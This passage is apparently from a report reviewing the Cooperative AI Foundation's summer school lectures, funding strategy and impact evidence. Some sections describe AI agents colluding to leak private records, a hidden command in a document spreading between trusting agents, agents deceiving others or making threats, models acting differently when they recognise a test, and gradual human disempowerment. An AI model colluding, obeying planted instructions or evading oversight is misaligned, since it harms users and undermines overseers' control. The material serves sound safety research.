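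Their remedy gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group with 10% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 90% of the options to it. The minority here prefers the 99 neutral statements, so it can block the insult. But this protection depends on what the model tends to write. If half its statements were insulting, the same minority could no longer block them. Whoever chooses the model therefore has some power over the outcome, and Chooi and colleagues accept that voters must find the model's range of statements broadly acceptable.

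In Marlow, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, told Zarinah Agnew of the Collective Intelligence Project how Taiwan dealt with fake online adverts. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, a representative online deliberation produced the idea of slowing connections to the servers that host harmful material instead of censoring it. Taiwan also used Polis when developing its national policy on ride-sharing. These cases show that governments can act on online deliberation, but not that it produced better policies than officials would have written alone.

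### Whose preferences does a model learn?

Developers also make a collective decision when they train a chatbot on human ratings. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high scores. Rachel Freedman's 2024 lecture, *Computational Social Choice and AI Value Learning*, connected this subject to voting theory. Class Central mentions misspecification problems in RLHF, where the training goal differs from what people want.

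Voting theory is relevant when raters disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer blunt answers and 40 prefer gentle ones. A single score puts blunt answers ahead, and a chatbot that maximises it will be blunt with everyone. Sometimes no single ranking matches all the majority preferences. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The developers have to choose how to break this cycle, because the raters' preferences don't determine how.

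Freedman had earlier worked on kidney exchange, where a computer matches donors with patients. Fish and colleagues include her work in a line of research on "virtual democracy", in which a system learns people's views on ethical dilemmas, predicts which option each person would choose in a new case and combines the predictions. This makes the collective choice explicit, whereas a single score can hide it. But the result still depends on whom the developers ask and whether the model predicts their views correctly.

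### Norms, laws and institutions

The Marlow participants used Polis to vote on statements about cooperative AI. They broadly agreed that AI systems should be cautious in cooperating and not too trusting, but disagreed about whether AI systems will need explicit rules for when to cooperate. Lectures by Gillian Hadfield, Noam Kolt and Tan Zhi-Xuan suggest different approaches to this question.

Hadfield called her Santa Cruz lecture *Normative Intelligence*. Two years earlier, she had argued for the importance of norms in a seminar described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Foundations of Cooperative Intelligence*. Hadfield starts with cooperation, arguing that humans would not exist without their evolved capacity for it and that the ability to read a group's rules and help maintain them is at the core of human intelligence. Most models of intelligence start instead with individuals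 who pursue their own goals, and treat cooperation as a strategic problem that comes up when they meet.

A car trained by self-play that could read the rules would detect which side of the road others drive on and do the same. Maintaining the rules is more demanding, since the agent would also have to respond when others break them. Even if Hadfield is right about humans, AI may not have to develop the same way, and poker programs became very strong without any such ability. Her argument applies best to AI that has to operate among people. It also leaves a moral problem, because an agent that is good at upholding a group's rules will uphold the unjust ones too.

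Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University, lectured in Toronto on what he calls legal alignment, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. This means designing AI systems to follow the law, and also using legal methods and principles to guide how developers align AI in general. For instance, courts have long experience in applying broadly worded rules to cases that nobody foresaw, and AI systems must do the same with their instructions.

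Law has the advantage of being public, and societies already have ways to make and change it. But Kolt asked whether increasingly powerful AI systems would obey it, and why. Fines and prison deter people, but they do little to deter a system with no money or freedom to lose. He pointed out that AI agents already use and produce law as well as being subject to it. If AI systems help write the rules that bind them, their obedience to law becomes a weaker safeguard.

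Tan Zhi-Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, expects a future in which many people and organisations deploy AI systems for different ends. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* describes a seminar on this theme from January 2026, about six months before the Toronto lecture. Xuan wants to build agents that are cooperative by design, which reason explicitly about people's goals and the limits people want them to respect. Xuan argues that this would make them more reliable than current generative AI.

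Xuan also studies institutions, such as automated negotiation and market intermediaries, that could help these agents and people cooperate on a large scale. Such institutions could resolve social dilemmas very efficiently, but Xuan warns that they need a richer account of human values than a list of preferences to trade off. For example, a system that negotiates the sale of a family farm might treat the family's attachment to it as another item with a price.

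The three approaches can lead to different behaviour. On a road where everyone drives slightly above the speed limit, a self-driving car that follows the group's actual norms would keep up with the traffic, while one that follows the law would slow down. A car built on Xuan's approach might work out that its passenger is late for a train and negotiate with other cars for priority. Hadfield's approach relies on the agent's social understanding, Kolt's on rules that outsiders can check, and Xuan's on good reasoning and well-designed institutions. A designer could combine them, but would still have to decide which to follow when they conflict.

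### Threats that arise between agents

Christian Schroeder de Witt lectured in Marlow on multi-agent security, which means protecting systems of many interacting AI agents. Some threats arise only when agents interact, and interaction can make other threats worse. Suppose one agent can read a company's private records but can't send messages outside, while another can send messages but can't read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can, so testing each agent separately would miss the problem.

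A false instruction can also spread if agents trust each other. A command hidden in a document might fool the first agent that reads it, and other agents might then act on what it tells them. Schroeder de Witt presented security as a foundation of human cooperation and a precondition for AI safety. Most of the methods in the other lectures also need security, including programs that cooperate by reading each other's code.

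### Gradual disempowerment

Nora Ammann's Marlow lecture was about a danger that needs neither an attacker nor a malfunction. People might slowly lose their influence over society as AI takes over more of their work and decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), with Ammann as a co-author, set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
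2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some existing incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue these rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from AI, for example, can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
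6. People could eventually become unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps even to meet their basic needs. This loss could be permanent.

The second step is the most important. Wages have made up about 60% of US national income for over a century, so businesses and governments have had good reason to care whether people are healthy, educated and willing to work. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by taxes on AI profits to oil states, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. People might grow richer for a while as they lost influence, which would make the danger harder to see.

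Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not stop this even if they noticed it, because companies and countries that held back would lose out to those that didn't. Using one social system to correct another can also backfire. For example, if governments share out the wealth from AI, people keep an income but come to depend on a state that depends less on them.

The argument also applies to the voting tools above. Online deliberation could give people more influence, but a model that predicts their opinions could become a reason to stop asking for them. The final vote that Fish and colleagues propose would guard against this.

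Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as political resistance and open conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could provoke a backlash long before people lost it. Jedlička therefore thinks sudden social upheaval is more plausible than a smooth decline.

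Kulveit and colleagues wrote before Jedlička, but they partly answer his criticism by arguing that AI could weaken resistance. Governments have always had to fear revolt and rely on soldiers and police who might refuse orders. With AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, a government could predict unrest and suppress it without relying on many people. This is a reason to doubt that resistance would succeed, but not that it would happen, so Jedlička's criticism of the smooth decline still applies. A backlash has a better chance of succeeding while governments still need people to carry out their orders.

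## How does the school serve the foundation's aims, and is there evidence that it works?

The summer school is a small part of the foundation's work. The foundation started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder. Its mission is to support research that makes advanced AI better at cooperating in ways that benefit everyone, according to its job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer* (2026). In 2024 it spent £1.73 million, including £1.03 million on grants and about £250,000 on events, according to its accounts. The events budget paid for both the school and a retreat for 38 senior researchers. Divided evenly among those researchers and the school's 46 attendees, it comes to about £3,000 each, not counting staff time. Events brought in only £7,038 that year, so donations pay for nearly all of the school.

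### What the foundation thinks is worth funding

The Cooperative AI Foundation argued in its 2024 strategy that only a tiny fraction of the world's AI research capacity goes into studying how AI systems interact, even though systems that are safe on their own can do harm together. It also hopes AI assistants could help people cooperate on problems such as climate change and war. In the strategy, the foundation discusses both encouraging and controlling cooperation among AI systems, because some cooperation is unwelcome.

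On its website, the Cooperative AI Foundation lists three tests for judging possible work. Work is important if it would help make advanced AI more cooperative in ways that benefit everyone, neglected if it would not happen without the foundation's support, and tractable if researchers can make progress on it. For example, stopping a warehouse company's robots from blocking one another is tractable, but the company will probably pay for a solution itself, so a charity's money would change little. A test for secret collusion between different companies' AI agents may have no buyer, so it is more likely to be neglected.

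According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025), these tests make the foundation unlikely to fund commercially valuable research and lead it to give low priority to settings where all the agents share a goal. The foundation also considers coordination between self-driving cars too narrow an application. But self-driving cars were one of the main applications in Eugene Vinitsky's Marlow lecture, so the school teaches some things that the foundation would be less keen to fund.

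Neglectedness can also change quickly. In June 2026 the foundation launched a research call worth up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, a British government research agency. That maximum is two-thirds the size of the foundation's original commitment.

### Skills that can also do harm

Many of the skills that help agents cooperate are dual-use, meaning they can also cause harm. An agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Both drivers therefore have a reason to do it first, and if both do it they crash. Understanding what others think helps an agent find a fair deal, but also helps it deceive them. *7 Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, also lists opponent shaping and punishment, which both social norms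 and extortion depend on.

The foundation's answer is differential progress, which means advancing the skills that reliably benefit everyone faster than those that can also do harm. The course compares this to inventing seat belts before fast cars. According to the course, nobody yet knows clearly what this would mean in cooperative AI, partly because it is hard to design protection against accidents that haven't happened. It advises researchers to think about the risks whenever they choose a topic or decide whether to publish, and to consult safety-minded colleagues, since publication is hard to undo.

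Cecilia Elena Tilli offered another defence in *Cooperative AI*, a personal blog post from before the 2024 school. She agreed that these skills are potentially dangerous but argued that other developers are already building them, so the field should study them and steer their use. This is a good reason to measure such skills and look for safeguards, but not to fund building them, because work that others will do anyway doesn't meet the foundation's own criterion of neglectedness.

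The foundation has sometimes funded research on the risky side of that line. It reports a £10,000 grant to Akbir Khan, who was on the 2023 school's schedule, for a project on scaling up opponent shaping. Such research may well be worth the risk, since shaping can lead agents to cooperate. Safe Pareto improvements are easier to justify, because by design they leave no party worse off.

### How the lectures pass on these priorities

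Lewis Hammond's lectures are the most direct link between the school and the foundation's strategy. He has lectured at all four schools, and his 2024 talk, *How to do Research that Matters*, is required viewing in *8 Prioritisation*, the last unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course. After watching it, students draft a research agenda that explains why their work matters and how it fits with what others are doing. They also argue for an addition to the foundation's list of funding priorities.

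In Toronto, Hammond discussed how future AI capabilities could make some problems more or less important, and how research can backfire. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the areas he recommended included evaluating groups of agents, detecting collusion, and "agentic inequality", the gap between people with powerful AI agents and people without them.

Tilli's Marlow lecture was about the properties of individual agents. She distinguished capabilities (what an agent can do) from dispositions (what it tends to do). For example, an agent may be able to lie but rarely do so. The Cooperative AI Foundation called both top research priorities and listed them as high-priority areas in its 2025 grant call.

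Four months later Tilli explained the reasoning in the Cooperative AI Foundation essay *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. She argues that we can learn little about how advanced agents will behave by having language models play the prisoner's dilemma. The models have probably seen the game in training, and small changes in wording can change their choices. They may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Current agents pursue goals poorly, so one that cooperates may have failed to notice that defecting would serve its goals better, and a more capable successor might notice.

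Her alternative has two parts. Researchers would find out how a given property affects the outcome when agents interact, and separately measure how far a particular agent has that property. She lists 27 properties in five groups, drawn from a workshop at the foundation's 2025 retreat. Most of the groups have an obvious counterpart among the lectures:

| Group of properties | Example question | Lecture on a related subject |
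|---|---|---|
| Basic motives | Will the agent accept a cost to benefit others? | Zhijing Jin, 2026 |
| Modelling itself and others | Can it predict how others will respond? | Marc Lanctot, 2026 |
| Communication and commitments | Does it keep commitments that turn out to be costly? | Vincent Conitzer, 2025 |
| Norms | Can it recognise a group's existing norms? | Gillian Hadfield, 2024 |
| Strategy | Can it judge which coalition to join? | Kate Larson, 2025 |

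The list of properties may leave out something important, and an agent could behave well in one group and badly in another. Tilli would use simulated games to check predictions made from the properties, which seems sensible but means the games are still needed. A later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only when an agent interacts with others.

### What the lectures leave out

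The foundation's fullest account of the dangers is Hammond and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). It names three ways in which groups of agents can fail:

- **Miscoordination:** agents fail to coordinate even though their goals are compatible.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals harm one another.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people need them not to.

It also lists seven factors that make these failures more likely: information asymmetries (some agents know things that others don't), network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment problems, emergent agency (a group acting like an agent in its own right) and multi-agent security.

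The lectures cover some of these topics well. Caspar Oesterheld's lecture on choosing among equilibria covered how to avoid miscoordination and conflict, Conitzer's work deals with commitment, and Christian Schroeder de Witt lectured on security. But none of the lectures with a known title or description seems to be mainly about collusion, network effects or emergent agency. The lectures lean towards game theory with a few agents, while several of the seven factors matter most in large populations of agents.

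The June 2026 call is about such populations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million in four areas: realistic test environments, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment, and oversight of agents already in use. Jin's Toronto lecture introduced tools for simulating many agents, and Tan Zhi-Xuan's covered institutions for AI and people, but the rest of that August's school had little on these areas. The school ended two days before the call's deadline, too late to help most applicants.

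Audrey Tang, Ariel Procaccia and Nisarg Shah presented work on voting and deliberation, which has no obvious place in the call but serves the foundation's wider hope that AI will help people cooperate. The school thus covers human cooperation more broadly than the call does, but gives less attention to large populations of agents. The online course partly fills that gap with a unit on large and complex systems.

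### A place among other programmes

Someone new to the field could take the online course, attend the school, win a PhD fellowship and later apply for a research grant. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI* describes the online course, which lasts eight weeks, takes about five hours a week and assumes little prior knowledge. The summer 2026 course ran from 6 July to 28 August, so it overlapped with the Toronto school and couldn't fully prepare anyone for it.

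The later steps are much harder to reach. In 2024 the foundation chose 16 PhD fellows from 150 applicants and fully funded eight of them. It funded three research projects from just over 350 applications. In 2025 it added a grant track for early-career researchers, with budgets of up to £100,000. It also supports a research fellowship in Cape Town, which it ran with the University of Cape Town and other partners, according to its *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026).

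Several of these programmes use the lecture recordings. The course includes Hammond's, and the foundation's *Cooperative AI Events* page suggested that the 2025 participants use earlier recordings to build common knowledge before they arrived.

Some people appear in more than one programme. Nathaniel Sauerberg of the University of Texas gave an online seminar on safe Pareto improvements in March 2026, and Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town gave one in May on training agents for mixed-motive settings from recorded data, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of seminars. Both then attended the summer school in Toronto, where Formanek won the prize for best poster and Sauerberg was a runner-up. Sauerberg also belonged to the team that won best project.

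These cases show that the programmes draw on the same community, but not that the school brought either man into it. Both had given seminars before they attended the school, and Sauerberg had already written a paper with Oesterheld, one of the Toronto lecturers. An advanced programme can succeed without bringing in new people if it leads to better work or new collaborations, but these are harder to count than new entrants.

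### Lecturers with ties to the foundation

Many lecturers advise or govern the foundation, and several have also received funding from it. Conitzer's laboratory received $500,000, Procaccia received $233,264, and Michael Wellman and a colleague received $347,424. A grant of £166,370 to Jakob Foerster's Oxford group paid for Schroeder de Witt's postdoctoral post. He lectured in Marlow after the grant ended.

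Of the nine Marlow speakers from outside the foundation's staff, six were trustees, advisers or recipients of its grants. The other three were Nora Ammann, Vinitsky and Zarinah Agnew, whose organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, had run a workshop with the foundation in 2023. In Toronto, leaving aside Tilli, who used to work for the foundation, none of the six outside lecturers was a trustee or adviser or appears on its list of grants up to December 2024. Some may have received grants since.

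These ties are natural in a small field, where the people best able to teach a subject are often those a funder would support anyway. External reviewers play an important part in assessing grant applications from the foundation's advisers. The ties still narrow the range of views. The lecturers disagree about methods, and Hammond warned about research that backfires, but no known lecture argues that the field is a mistake or that the money would do more good if spent on making individual AI systems safe.

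The funder, Macroscopic Ventures, is also linked to the teaching through Jesse Clifton, a grantmaker there who is a trustee of the foundation and was on the London schedule. The foundation wants its new chief executive to find a wider range of funders, which would make it less dependent on one donor's view of the field.

### What the survey can and can't show

The main published evidence that the school works is one figure from the foundation's survey. *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) reports that 74% of respondents said the 2024 school had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Neither this announcement nor the foundation's accounts gives the number of respondents. The figure could mean 34 of all 46 attendees, but it could also mean, for example, 23 of 31 respondents. In that case, if the other 15 attendees gained no motivation, the true share would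 be only half.

The figure is hard to interpret even if everyone responded. The foundation selects applicants partly for their motivation, and someone already committed to the field may have had no room for an increase. Some of the remaining 26% could therefore be the most committed people there. On the other hand, people who have just enjoyed several days together may overestimate how much their plans have changed. Good ratings are also common. The AI Education Foundation, a charity, runs another AI summer school, and its *Trustees' Annual Report* (2024) says 95.5% of respondents would recommend it. The questions were different, so the two figures don't show which school is better.

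The foundation acknowledges that this evidence is early. Tilli wrote that its work typically takes years to have a measurable effect, so the report mostly describes activities and the reasons for expecting them to help. The trustees had said the report would be the start of tracking results from year to year. But as of September 2026, the foundation's blog listed no second general impact report, and its write-ups of the Marlow and Toronto schools contain no survey results.

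Manuela Chacon-Chamorro's account of the Marlow school gives a better idea of what a participant might gain. She presented a poster on how groups of AI agents recover from disruption, and was most struck by the community. She wrote that she had met researchers working on closely related questions and returned with "new perspectives, collaborations". However, she was already a doctoral student with a paper on the subject, and she published her account two days after the school ended, too early to show whether those collaborations lasted.

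The project prize in Toronto suggests that participants can apply what the school teaches. The foundation praised the winners for using its three tests, a theory of change and the idea of backfire risks. The prize doesn't show whether participants go on to choose better research, and the foundation that awarded it had also taught the ideas.

None of this shows what attendees would have done without the school. Suppose 20 of the 46 people at Santa Cruz go on to publish on cooperative AI. The school added two researchers if 18 of them would have done so anyway, but 15 if only five would have. A survey of attendees alone can't distinguish these cases. YouTube view counts wouldn't help either, since they show how often people start a video but not what they do afterwards.

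Other organisers have used or recommended stronger methods than a single survey. Organizational Mycology's *Evaluation of the 2025 Hertz Summer Workshop* combined surveys, interviews and direct observation, and collected evidence before, during and after the event. Aspen Digital's *Two Years of Public AI* recommends contacting attendees again three to six months later, when they can report collaborations that have actually happened. Neither method compares attendees with people who didn't attend.

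The foundation could make that comparison by following applicants it only just rejected. Suppose 40% of attendees and 25% of these near-misses were working in the field two years later. With one year's data, about 45 people in each group, the margin of error on that 15-point gap would be about 19 points, too large to rule out chance. The four schools have had a little over 200 attendees in total. With as many near-misses, the margin would fall to about 9 points, small enough to detect the gap. The near-misses would probably have been slightly weaker candidates, so the comparison would still overstate the school's effect a little.

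In its advertisement for a chief executive, the foundation said that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected, and that its activities "may need to evolve". A student who started a PhD after the 2024 school may not finish until 2028 or later. If the most important decisions about AI agents come before then, a school that helps people already in the field could do more good than one that recruits beginners, even if it adds fewer researchers.
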